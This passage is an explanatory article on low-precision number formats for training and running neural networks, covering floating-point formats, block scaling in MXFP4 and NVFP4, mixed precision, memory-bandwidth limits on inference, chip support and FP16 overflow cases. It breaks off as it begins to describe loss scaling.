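# Low-precision training and inference of neural networks: numerical precision, training stability and deployment hardware

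## How are a network's numbers stored in fewer bits?

Low-precision computing in machine learning means training and running neural networks with numbers of 16, 8 or 4 bits instead of the 32 that programs once used. A computer stores a network as a large collection of numbers, along with instructions for multiplying and adding them. Halving the bits per number halves the memory the collection occupies, and a chip with circuits for the smaller format does more multiplications per second. But a format with fewer bits has fewer distinct values, so nearly every number is rounded slightly when converted to it, and these rounding errors can add up over billions of operations.

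According to *Four Over Six* (Cook, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the usual training format has changed from 32-bit numbers (FP32) to one 16-bit format (FP16) and then to another (BF16), while some runs use 8 bits and researchers are studying 4-bit training. What is lost at each step depends on how these formats work and which of a network's numbers are stored in them.

### Weights, activations, gradients and three multiplications

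A network's *weights* are the parameters that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. A large language model has billions of them. *Activations* are the intermediate results that the network computes, layer by layer, from a particular input. *Gradients* exist only during training. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss, the measure of the network's error, changes as that weight changes. The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight updates, also keeps some numbers of its own, called the *optimizer state*. Adam, a very common optimizer, stores two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Programmers call any array of such numbers a *tensor*.

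Most of the arithmetic happens in linear layers, which multiply a matrix of activations by a matrix of weights. Write $X$ for a layer's inputs, with one row per token (a word or piece of a word), $W$ for its weights, $Y$ for its outputs, and $\partial Y$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. A training step then takes three matrix multiplications per layer:

- forward, $Y = XW$, which produces the layer's output;
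- the gradient for the inputs, $\partial X = \partial Y\,W^{\top}$, which the preceding layer needs in order to compute its own gradients;
- the gradient for the weights, $\partial W = X^{\top}\,\partial Y$, which goes to the optimizer.

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) calls the three matrix multiplications used to train a linear layer Fprop (the forward pass), Dgrad (gradients for the layer's inputs) and Wgrad (gradients for its weights). Each requires the same number of individual multiplications, so the backward pass, which consists of Dgrad and Wgrad, takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. A trained model needs only Fprop to answer questions.

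Each of $X$, $W$ and $\partial Y$ enters two of the three products. Cook and colleagues point out that the fast 4-bit circuits on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips require both inputs in the 4-bit format, so weights, activations and gradients must all be rounded. A rounding error in the forward product changes what the network computes. An error in the gradient for the inputs travels back through every earlier layer, while an error in the gradient for the weights affects only that layer's update.

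### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, a few bits hold an exponent (the power of two), and the rest hold the mantissa, the digits after a leading 1. Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, an industry standard that seven companies drew up, give the value as

$$v = (-1)^S \times 2^{E-\text{bias}} \times \left(1 + \frac{M}{2^m}\right)$$

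where $S$, $E$ and $M$ are the three fields read as whole numbers, $m$ is the number of mantissa bits, and the bias is a constant that lets the exponent go negative. When $E$ is 0, the leading 1 becomes a 0 and the power of two stays at $1-\text{bias}$. These *subnormal* numbers fill the gap between zero and the smallest ordinary value.

The 4-bit format E2M1 has a sign bit, two exponent bits, one mantissa bit and a bias of 1. Its non-negative values are 0 and 0.5 for $E=0$, 1 and 1.5 for $E=1$, 2 and 3 for $E=2$, and 4 and 6 for $E=3$. With the sign bit there are sixteen codes but fifteen distinct values, since zero occurs twice. The gaps between values are 0.5 up to 2, 1 from 2 to 4, and 2 from 4 to 6. In every floating-point format the gap doubles at each power of two, so the rounding error stays roughly proportional to the size of the number. The mantissa bits set how finely a format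 divides the interval between consecutive powers of two, which is its *precision*, and the exponent bits set how many of these intervals it covers, which is its *dynamic range*.

Integer formats have no exponent, so their values are evenly spaced. The largest INT4 value is 7 times the smallest positive one, compared with 12 times in the 4-bit floating-point format E2M1.

| Format | Bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 |
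|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| TF32 | 19 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00098 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| INT8 | 8 | none | none | 127 | 1 |
| FP4 E2M1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| INT4 | 4 | none | none | 7 | 1 |

The integer rows show whole numbers before any scale factor. TF32 is the only format here that is never used to store data in memory. NVIDIA describes it as a mode of the chip's multiplication circuits. The data stay in FP32, and the circuits cut the inputs to 10 mantissa bits just before multiplying, which saves time but no memory.

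FP16 uses more of its 16 bits for precision, while BF16 uses more for range. The smallest ordinary (normal) value is about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ in FP16 and 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ in BF16, but FP16 separates neighbouring values eight times as finely. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) discusses this contrast. BF16 is FP32 without its last 16 mantissa bits. It became the training default because almost no values in a network fall outside its range.

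An 8-bit format has fewer bits to divide between exponent and mantissa. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) recommends two versions, E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients, which need the wider range. In the later standard, *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)* (Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues, 2023), the range of E4M3 is 18 doublings and that of E5M2 is 32. E4M3 reaches 18 only because it has no code for infinity and keeps a single mantissa pattern for "not a number", the result of an invalid operation. The freed codes raise its largest value from 240 to 448. Other FP8 designs have slightly different exponent limits; *Unit Scaling* (2023) compares two families and finds no significant departure from ordinary floating point in either.

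### Rounding, overflow, underflow and absorption

*Quantization* converts a number to a coarser format, usually by rounding it to the nearest available value. Thinking Machines Lab's *End-to-End 4-Bit Training*, from November 2026, gives the example of 3.2, which becomes 3 when the neighbouring values are 3 and 4, an error of −0.2. A number exactly halfway between two values goes to the one whose last mantissa bit is 0, so that ties do not all round in the same direction. In E2M1, 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4. Stochastic rounding, an alternative used mostly for gradients, rounds up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average result equals the original number.

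*Overflow* happens when a number is too large for the format. BF16 can store 70,000 with some rounding, but in FP16 it becomes infinity, and any sum that includes it is then infinite or undefined. The FP8 standard also requires a saturating mode, which replaces any number that is too large with the format's largest value, so 1,000 becomes 448 in E4M3.

*Underflow* occurs when a value is too close to zero for the format to represent and is rounded to zero. The smallest positive value in E4M3 is 2⁻⁹, about 0.002, so 0.0005 rounds to zero. In FP16, this happens to values below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Gradients are often very small, and when one rounds to zero, the information about which way to move the weight is lost.

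*Absorption*, where adding a small number to a larger one leaves the larger one unchanged, can happen even when both numbers are well within the format's range. For example, BF16 values just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so 1 + 0.003 rounds back to 1. More mantissa bits would help by reducing this spacing, but more exponent bits would only extend the range.

Rounding can stop a running total from growing. A program that repeatedly adds 1 to a BF16 total gets stuck at 256, because the next number BF16 can represent is 258, and 257, which is halfway between them, rounds back to 256. In FP32, the total gets stuck at 16,777,216. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, often thousands of them, so hardware keeps the running total in a wider format than the inputs.

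### Shared scales

An 8-bit or 4-bit format covers too narrow a range to store a network's values directly. For each value $x$, the stored number is instead $q = \text{round}(x/s)$, where $s$ is a scale shared by a group of values. Multiplying $q$ by $s$ recovers an approximation of $x$. The scale is usually the largest magnitude in the group divided by the largest value the format can represent, so that the whole group just fits.

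Using one scale for a whole network takes less overhead than using one per tensor, but it can reduce accuracy because different tensors may need different scales. Micikevicius and colleagues tested this on a GPT-3-style model with 1.3 billion parameters by fixing the same exponent bias for every tensor. When they converted only the inputs of matrix multiplications to the 8-bit format E4M3, several biases matched the 16-bit original. When they also converted the residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer, no single bias was good enough. With the standard bias, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 12.59, compared with 10.19 for the original.

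Finer per-channel scales give each row or column of a weight matrix its own factor, and are common for INT8 weights. Per-block scaling divides the tensor into small groups, each with its own scale. In the FP8 baseline of *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, each 128-by-128 block of weights shares a scale, as does each run of 128 activations or gradients. These local scales accommodate the range of gradient values that previously required E5M2's extra exponent bit, so the baseline could use E4M3 for gradients too.

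4-bit formats need much smaller blocks. The two dominant ones, MXFP4 and NVFP4, both use the E2M1 grid. MXFP4, from the standard by Rouhani and colleagues, gives each block of 32 values an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two from 2⁻¹²⁷ to 2¹²⁷. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores each block's scale as an E4M3 number, which can also fall between powers of two. Because E4M3 numbers can't exceed 448, NVFP4 needs a second, FP32 scale for the whole tensor to bring the block scales into range.

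The cost per value follows directly. A block takes up the bits of its elements plus the bits of its scale:

- MXFP4: (32 × 4 + 8) ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits per value
- NVFP4: (16 × 4 + 8) ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits per value

The tensor-wide scale adds a negligible 32 bits to an array of perhaps millions of values. At 4.5 bits per value, NVFP4 should need about 3.6 times less memory than FP16 and 1.8 times less than FP8. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* gives similar figures of roughly 3.5 and 1.8.

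The extra quarter of a bit allows smaller blocks, and the E4M3 scale also fits values to the grid more closely. Take a block whose largest value is slightly more than 3. The ideal scale is slightly more than 0.5, which would put that value at 6, the top of the grid. MXFP4 can't use that scale because its scales must be powers of two. NVIDIA's engineers round up to the next one, which is 1, because clipping the largest values had caused trouble in earlier training runs. The largest value then rounds to 3, which leaves 4 and 6 unused in a grid with only seven positive values.

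Scales add little arithmetic because they come outside the sum. For two blocks with scales $s_A$ and $s_B$ and elements $a_i$ and $b_i$, the product is

$$s_A\, s_B \sum_i a_i b_i$$

so the chip multiplies and adds the 4-bit numbers first and applies the scales once per block. This works only if each block runs along the direction of the sum, and that direction changes between the forward product and the gradient for the inputs, where the weight matrix appears transposed. With ordinary blocks of 16 in a line, one weight would fall into different blocks in the two passes and could round to two different values. The backward pass would then compute the gradient of a slightly different function from the one the network had just used. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* avoids this by giving weights a common scale over squares of 16 by 16, which come out the same either way round.

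### What one outlier does to a block

An *outlier* is a value much larger than its neighbours. Suppose the eight numbers 0.6, −0.9, 1.2, 0.3, −1.8, 2.4, −0.4 and 3.0 share one scale. The largest is 3.0, so the scale is 3.0 ÷ 6 = 0.5. If an outlier of 60 replaces the 3.0, the scale becomes 60 ÷ 6 = 10.

| Original | Divided by 0.5 | Nearest grid value | Restored | With the outlier: divided by 10 | Restored |
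|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 |
| −0.9 | −1.8 | −2 | −1.0 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0 |
| −1.8 | −3.6 | −4 | −2.0 | −0.18 | 0 |
| 2.4 | 4.8 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| −0.4 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 3.0, or 60 | 6 | 6 | 3.0 | 6 | 60 |

Without the outlier, every number is recovered approximately, with a largest error of 0.4. With it, the 60 is stored exactly and the other seven numbers round to zero. The smallest positive value in E2M1 is 0.5, so anything up to 0.25 after scaling rounds to zero. Since the largest number in a block is scaled to 6, any number no more than 1/24 as large is lost. In E4M3 the threshold is about 1/459,000, so an outlier that has little effect in this 8-bit format can round all the other numbers in a 4-bit E2M1 block to zero.

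In MXFP4 the outlier would change too, because the scale must be a power of two and 10 is not. Rounding the scale up to 16 turns 60 into 64. The minimum rule in the standard gives a scale of 8 instead, which clips 60 to 48. At that scale, 2.4 is the only ordinary value that does not round to zero, but it becomes 4. Small blocks limit the number of neighbours one outlier can affect to at most 15 in NVFP4 and 31 in MXFP4, but they do not prevent these errors.

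A block without outliers can still fit the NVFP4 grid badly. Cook and colleagues give the example of a block containing 10, 20, 30 and 40. Scaling the largest value to 6 requires a scale of 6.67, which rounds to 6.5 in E4M3. The value 30 then becomes 4.62, which rounds to 4 because the grid has nothing between 4 and 6, and it comes back as 26. Scaling the largest value to 4 instead gives a scale of 10 and no error. But the same choice adds error to a block containing 15, 30, 120 and 180, which the ordinary scale reproduces exactly, so their method tries both scales and keeps the one with the smaller squared error. In simulations with Meta's model Llama-3.1-8B, they found that scaled values around 5, which fall in the gap between 4 and 6, accounted for most of the harm from NVFP4, while rounding the scales themselves caused very little.

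### Mixed precision

Almost all "4-bit" models use more than 4 bits for some of their numbers. *Mixed precision* means using a coarse format for most of the multiplication and finer formats for the parts that are sensitive to rounding. *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (2023) describes an 8-bit training method in which software stores values in higher precision, converts them to FP8 immediately before each matrix multiplication, and gets the result back in higher precision.

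Four-bit training follows the same plan with more exceptions. In the 12-billion-parameter model of *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, the inputs to all three multiplications are in NVFP4, the chip adds up the products in FP32, and the outputs are in BF16 or FP32. The embeddings (which turn tokens into vectors), the attention calculations, the normalization steps and the output layer stay in BF16 or FP32. The linear layers in the first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks, about 16% of all its linear layers, also stay in these formats; a model with every linear layer in 4 bits diverged. The optimizer keeps its state in FP32 and adds its updates to FP32 *master weights*. With Adam, each weight therefore has 96 bits of FP32 data in addition to the 4.5 bits used in the multiplications, so this kind of training saves far more in arithmetic than in memory for the weights.

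Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling 2 Small with a newer recipe that used three main formats. Forward passes in the expert layers ran in NVFP4. These layers are groups of parallel sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token. Backward passes ran in MXFP8, an 8-bit format that takes 8.25 bits per value because every 32 values also store a shared power-of-two scale. The third format was BF16.

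A label such as "4-bit" is even less specific for a trained model, because it can refer to the weights alone. Engineers write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4 when both are in 4 bits. W4A16 reduces the storage for weights and the time it takes to fetch them from memory, but only W4A4 also lets a chip multiply in 4 bits.

*Post-training quantization* (PTQ) converts a finished model to fewer bits without training it further. *Quantization-aware training* (QAT) trains the model with the rounding in place, so that the weights adapt to the coarser format. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two prominent examples of QAT. OpenAI's gpt-oss stores its expert layers, which hold over 90% of its parameters, in MXFP4, so the 120-billion-parameter version can run on a single 80 GB chip. DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, stores its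 expert weights and one part of its attention mechanism in 4 bits and the rest in FP8.

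## Why are networks trained at one precision and run at another?

Training changes a network's weights by tiny amounts over many thousands of steps, while inference (running the finished model) leaves them fixed. Suppose a weight of 1.0 should grow by 0.0001 at each of 100 steps. BF16 has no value between 1 and 1.0078, so a BF16 weight rounds back to 1.0 after every step, while an FP32 weight reaches 1.01. Rounding the finished FP32 weight to BF16 gives 1.0078, a one-time error of about 0.2%.

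Developers therefore keep FP32 master weights during training and discard them afterwards, along with Adam's running averages, because inference uses neither. For a model with 744 billion parameters, they take up about 8,900 GB.

Inference tolerates more rounding error than training mainly in the sense that its errors never enter the weights, where they could build up from one step to the next. They can still affect a long answer, because each new token depends on the model's earlier output. Thinking Machines Lab gives top priority to low rounding error in the forward passes of pretraining and in generating responses for reinforcement learning. It gives low rounding error less priority in backward passes, where random errors average out over the many tokens in a batch, and worries there about errors that tend in one direction.

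Cost pushes the same way. A developer pays for a training run once, but whoever hosts the model pays for every token it generates.

### Fetching weights and multiplying them

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, in a phase called *prefill*. It then generates the answer one token at a time, in a phase called *decode*, because each token depends on those before it. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe prefill as similar to training and often limited by arithmetic, and decode as limited by memory.

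The difference comes from how often the chip can reuse a weight once it has fetched it from memory. With a 10,000-token prompt, it can use each weight 10,000 times per fetch. When it writes for a single user, it uses each weight once and must fetch it again for the next token. Engineers measure this as *arithmetic intensity*, the number of operations per byte fetched. The *roofline model* then gives the highest speed a chip can reach:

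$$\text{operations per second} \le \min(P,\; B \times I)$$

where $P$ is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, $B$ its memory bandwidth and $I$ the arithmetic intensity. Below an intensity of $P/B$, bandwidth sets the limit.

NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in its GB300 systems, does 5 petaFLOPS (5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) in MXFP8, and NVIDIA gives its memory bandwidth as 8 TB/s. The chip must therefore do about 625 operations per byte read from memory to reach its peak arithmetic rate. Decoding for one user with 8-bit weights takes only two operations per byte, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip can reach at most about 0.3% of that peak.

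Moving data also takes more energy than computing with it. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put one 64-bit read from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for a floating-point operation. Those figures describe an old manufacturing process, so they are a better guide to the ratio than to a current chip's energy use.

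Servers raise the intensity of decode by batching, which means computing the next token for many users together so that each fetched weight serves all of them. *SPAD* (2025) found in simulations that a large batch, such as 256, can make arithmetic the limit in decode too, and that prompts of around 64 tokens can leave prefill short of bandwidth. Batching does not help with the KV cache, the stored attention data of earlier tokens, because each user has a separate one.

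Using fewer bits can speed up decode, because smaller weights take less time to fetch, and can speed up training and prefill, because low-precision circuits are faster. A W4A16 model has only the first benefit.

### The arithmetic for 744 billion parameters

Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University's *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token. Most of the parameters are in expert layers, which have 256 experts each, and every token uses 8 experts per layer. The server must store all 744 billion parameters, but it reads only 40 billion to generate one token for one user. The table assumes a single format for all the weights and uses Blackwell Ultra's 288 GB of memory and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

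| Format | Bytes per parameter | Weight storage | Fewest chips that hold it | Read per token | Ceiling at 8 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 | 1,490 GB | 6 | 80 GB | 100 tokens/s |
| FP8 | 1 | 744 GB | 3 | 40 GB | 200 tokens/s |
| NVFP4 | 0.56 | 420 GB | 2 | 22 GB | about 360 tokens/s |

In FP8, fetching the 40 GB takes 5 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds. Tripling the arithmetic rate would therefore save almost no time, but fetching 1.8 times fewer bytes raises the maximum speed by the same factor.

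The ceilings are for one chip's bandwidth. The model needs several chips, which can each read their share of it at the same time, so two chips would double the NVFP4 ceiling if they lost no time communicating. NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPU also has 288 GB of memory. NVIDIA described its bandwidth as up to 22 TB/s in July 2026, but as 19.2 TB/s in a November post (NVIDIA, 2026). At those bandwidths, the NVFP4 ceiling would be roughly 980 or 850 tokens per second per chip.

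*GLM-5.2 NVFP4*, an account by the coding service Umans of hosting a later model of the same size, gives the same estimates for FP8 and NVFP4. Umans served the 4-bit version at more than 200 tokens per second, with peaks near 250. The saving is slightly smaller than the table implies because the conversion left attention, the embeddings and a shared expert in higher precision. Attention and the shared expert run for every token, so they make up a larger share of the 40 billion active parameters than of the 744 billion total.

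Batching reduces the amount of data the server reads per user in a model with experts. If 100 users each need a token and the experts are chosen at random, together they will use about 96% of the experts. The server then reads nearly the whole model at each step, which in FP8 is about 7 GB per user instead of 40 GB without batching. But each expert processes only about three tokens, too few for arithmetic to be the limit. A model with many experts needs a far larger batch to be limited by arithmetic than a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token.

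Going from FP8 to NVFP4 frees about 324 GB. GLM-5 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 80 layers, so in BF16 the KV cache takes

$$80 \times 576 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 92\ \text{KB per token}$$

not counting the index that its sparse attention also keeps. The freed memory holds about 3.5 million tokens, or 27 conversations of 128,000 tokens each. An 8-bit cache would double that. GLM-5's developers also tested a more common attention design that stores 2,048 numbers per layer, and with that design the same memory would hold only seven such conversations.

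Sometimes the main gain from lower precision is using fewer chips. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) gives the example of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose weights take 140 GB in BF16 and need two 80 GB GPUs. In INT4 they take 35 GB and fit on one. The paper notes that eliminating communication between the two GPUs can save more time than the smaller weights do.

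### Why whole jobs speed up less than the arithmetic

On GB300, the peak rates are 15 petaFLOPS in NVFP4, 5 in MXFP8 and 2.5 in BF16. NVFP4 is six times as fast as BF16, although BF16 uses only 3.6 times as many bits. One reason is that a multiplier circuit's area grows roughly with the square of the number of mantissa bits, so a chip can fit many more small multipliers in the same space.

Whole jobs gain much less: Thinking Machines Lab measured speedups of 8% in pretraining and 20% in reinforcement learning over training entirely in MXFP8. If a fraction $f$ of a job's time becomes $k$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by

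$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

With $k = 3$, an 8% gain corresponds to an $f$ of about 11%, and a 20% gain to 25%. The company used NVFP4 only for forward passes in the expert layers, and forward passes account for a third of the arithmetic in training. Even a job made up entirely of expert layers would therefore run only 1.29 times as fast.

The rest of the time goes to work that 4-bit multiplication doesn't speed up. GPUs exchange data, programs calculate scales and round numbers, and the attention mechanism computes exponentials in its softmax step, which turns scores into proportions. As multiplication gets faster, this other work takes up a larger share of the time. Thinking Machines Lab found that communication became a bottleneck once the arithmetic was faster, and had to compress the exchanged data too. NVIDIA doubled the rate at which Blackwell Ultra computes exponentials because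 softmax can hold back the faster multiplication circuits.

Serving shows a similar gap. *QuantClaw* (2026) compared GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model from Zhipu, in BF16 and INT4. The comparison required at least 90% of requests to get a first token within 500 milliseconds and later tokens within 10 milliseconds each. Although INT4 uses a quarter as many bits as BF16, it raised throughput by only 14% on average, with 30% in one setting and 6% in another.

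### Which formats chips multiply natively

A chip supports a format natively if it has circuits that multiply numbers in that format. Any chip can store 4-bit numbers and convert them to a wider format before multiplying, but this saves only memory. The last column gives peak rates, in petaFLOPS, for recent data-centre chips.

| Chip | Native formats for matrix multiplication | 16-bit / 8-bit / 4-bit rate |
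|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Volta (V100, 2017) | FP16 | – |
| NVIDIA Turing (T4, RTX 20, 2018) | FP16, INT8, INT4 | – |
| NVIDIA Ampere (A100, 2020) | FP16, BF16, TF32, INT8, INT4 | – |
| NVIDIA Hopper (H100, 2022) | FP16, BF16, TF32, FP8, INT8 | 1 / 2 / none |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra (2025) | FP16, BF16, TF32, FP8, FP6, MXFP4, NVFP4, slow INT8 | 2.5 / 5 / 15 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | FP16, BF16, TF32, FP8, FP6, NVFP4, slow INT8 | 4 / 17.5 / 35 |
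| AMD MI355X (2025) | FP16, BF16, FP8, MXFP8, MXFP6, MXFP4, INT8 | 2.5 / 5 / 10 |
| AMD MI455X (2026) | FP16, BF16, FP8, MXFP8, MXFP6, MXFP4, INT8 | 5 / 20 / 40 |
| Google Ironwood TPU (2025) | BF16, FP8 | 2.3 / 4.6 / none |
| Amazon Trainium3 (2025) | FP16, BF16, MXFP8, MXFP4 | 0.7 / 2.5 / 2.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 (2026) | FP16, BF16, FP8, MXFP8, MXFP4 and Huawei's own HiF8 | – / 1 / 2 |
| NVIDIA RTX 50 laptop GPUs (2025) | FP16, BF16, FP8, FP4, INT8 | – |
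| Apple neural engine (A17 Pro, M4) | FP16, INT8 | – |
| Qualcomm Hexagon (Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 onward) | FP16, INT8, INT4 | – |

Chipmakers often quote peak rates with *sparsity*, which count multiplications that the chip skips when some inputs are zero. NVIDIA lists 720 petaFLOPS of FP8 for a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, or 10 per GPU, which is twice the ordinary rate in the table. According to Tom's Hardware, the 50 petaFLOPS that NVIDIA advertises for inference on Rubin also depends on sparsity.

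The newest data-centre chips are built for floating point. Rubin's INT8 rate is 0.25 petaOPS (quadrillion operations per second), one seventieth of its FP8 rate. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) reports that 4-bit integers are no faster than 8-bit ones on Blackwell, because the chip either carries out each 4-bit instruction as two 8-bit ones or has no 4-bit instruction. Phone chips still rely heavily on integers, so a format that suits a server is often a poor fit for a phone, and the model must then be converted again.

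Amazon's chip multiplies no faster in 4 bits than in 8, so moving from MXFP8 to MXFP4 saves only memory and bandwidth. AMD's hardware multiplies twice as fast in MXFP4 as in MXFP8, and its MI455X has 432 GB of memory. A 744-billion-parameter model stored entirely in MXFP4 would take about 395 GB, so it would fit on one MI455X with little room left for the KV cache.

According to ServeTheHome, AMD has also added fractional scales for MXFP4, which the standard format lacks, to reduce rounding error in 4-bit training. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that Huawei has doubled the expected FP4 performance of its coming Ascend 960PR. Martin (2026), in *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026*, notes that Google has split its eighth generation of TPUs into separate configurations for large-scale training and real-time reasoning.

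Bandwidth has long grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson calculate that from 2012 to 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic rate of NVIDIA's GPUs grew 80-fold and their bandwidth 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep widening. From Blackwell Ultra to Rubin, bandwidth grew 2.4-fold or 2.75-fold, depending on which of NVIDIA's figures is right. That is slower than FP8 arithmetic, which grew 3.5-fold, but faster than NVFP4 arithmetic, which grew 2.3-fold.

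### From master weights to a laptop

Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team, is small enough to run on anything from a server to a laptop. The first row of the table shows the usual training recipe, and the later rows show the versions a user might come across.

| Stage | Typical format | Where precision changes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | FP32 master weights, with BF16 or fewer bits in the multiplications | Software rounds a working copy at every step | The developer |
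| Released checkpoint | BF16 | One rounding from FP32 | The developer |
| Evaluation | BF16, or whatever the test server uses | Possibly on loading | The developer or an outside tester |
| Server | FP8 or NVFP4 | Once for the weights, and at every request for activations | The developer or the host |
| Laptop copy | 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations | Once for the weights | Whoever makes the file, and the user who picks it |

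The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes converting selected BF16 weights from the trained checkpoint to E4M3 for serving by plain rounding, without further training or sample data. Each output channel of a weight matrix has a fixed scale, while the server computes a new activation scale for every token. The KV cache is also in FP8, but the embeddings, output layer, normalization layers and the routers that choose the experts keep their original precision.

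Someone other than the model's developer often does the conversion. The release list in *QUASAR* (2026) includes five 4-bit versions of Qwen3.5-4B, from Red Hat AI and four other publishers. One is in NVFP4, two are in INT4 with different group sizes, and two are GGUF files, the format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers. Only one of the GGUF versions had further training to adapt it to 4 bits. All five could reasonably be called "Qwen3.5-4B in 4 bits", but they contain different weights.

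Laptop users usually convert a model to lower precision because memory bandwidth limits how fast it generates text. The model takes about 8 GB in BF16 and 2.3 GB at 4.5 bits per weight. Apple's basic M4 chip reads 120 GB/s from memory, so the conversion raises its maximum speed from 15 tokens per second to about 53, even though its circuits still multiply in 16 bits. The laptop serves only one user, so it can't spread each read of the weights across a batch of requests.

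The result of quantization can depend on the starting format as well as the final one. Zhipu publishes GLM-5.2 in both BF16 and FP8, according to the project page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. Umans served an NVFP4 copy that a third party had made from the FP8 release, while FriendliAI lists a copy made directly from BF16. Rounding twice can give a different result from rounding once. Ignoring scales, 2.55 rounds directly to 3 on the 4-bit grid. If it is first converted to E4M3, an FP8 format, it becomes 2.5, which is halfway between 2 and 3 and then rounds to 2.

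Published benchmark scores are measured at one precision, which is not always the one a user gets. Many hosts do not state which precision they serve. Umans praises Moonshot AI for stating that all its benchmark results for Kimi K2-Thinking come from the released INT4 model.

### When a BF16 model runs on FP16 hardware

A model trained in BF16 can fail when run in FP16, even though both formats use 16 bits. FP16 is more precise but has a smaller range. The weights nearly always fit, but activations that BF16 can represent may exceed FP16's maximum of 65,504 when the model runs. They then become infinities, which corrupt later computations and the output.

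T5, a text model from 2019, was an early case: Google trained it in BF16, and users who ran it in FP16 got infinities. Hugging Face's Transformers library now limits T5's activations to just below the FP16 maximum and keeps one matrix in each feed-forward layer in FP32.

Google's Gemma 3 ran into the same limit in 2025. *Gemma 3*, a guide from the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, reports that activations and gradients became infinite in FP16 on NVIDIA's T4, V100 and RTX 20 chips, which lack BF16 multiplication circuits. Google's Colab service offers the T4 free. In *Regarding the issue of errors in inference when converting to float16*, a user, LBJ6666, reported that only the 1-billion-parameter text model worked on a T4, while the versions that also read images repeated the same output. A Google employee got normal results from the 4-billion-parameter version on a T4 in BF16 and blamed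 the problem on FP16's narrower range.

FP32 would avoid the overflow, but Unsloth says it makes matrix multiplications 4 to 10 times slower. The company's fix keeps activations in BF16 between operations, converts them to FP16 for the matrix multiplications, and does the normalization steps in FP32.

Gemma 4 overflows FP16 in new places. *Fix float16 overflow in Gemma4 vision pooler* (Bluear7878, 2026) traced one failure to a step that multiplies image features by the square root of the layer's width. At a width of 4,096, for instance, the factor would be 64, so any feature above about 1,024 would overflow. According to Unsloth's *Gemma 4 Fine-tuning Guide*, the audio part fails because its code uses −1,000,000,000 to mask out positions that attention should ignore, and FP16 cannot represent a number that large.

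## What happens to gradients when they are rounded?

Backpropagation computes gradients layer by layer, from the loss back towards the input. The software adds up the weight gradients from every token in the batch, often across many chips, and the optimizer turns the total into an update for each weight. Rounding can discard bits at each of these stages.

### Gradients too small for FP16

Gradients often shrink as they pass backward through a network. If a gradient starts at 0.001 and each layer divides it by four, after eight layers it is 0.001 ÷ 65,536, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. FP16 rounds anything below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero, so earlier layers receive no gradient. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates an extreme case, a network in which every first-layer gradient underflows in FP16.

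Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, proposed the remedy that became standard, *loss scaling*. (Later papers usually credit the work to Micikevicius, a co-author and the first author of the FP8 proposal.) It relies on the fact that gradients are proportional to the loss $L$:

$$\frac{\partial (S \cdot L)}{\partial w} = S \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Multiplying one number, the loss, by a factor $S$ therefore multiplies every gradient by $S$, and the backward pass itself needs no changes. A training step then goes as follows:

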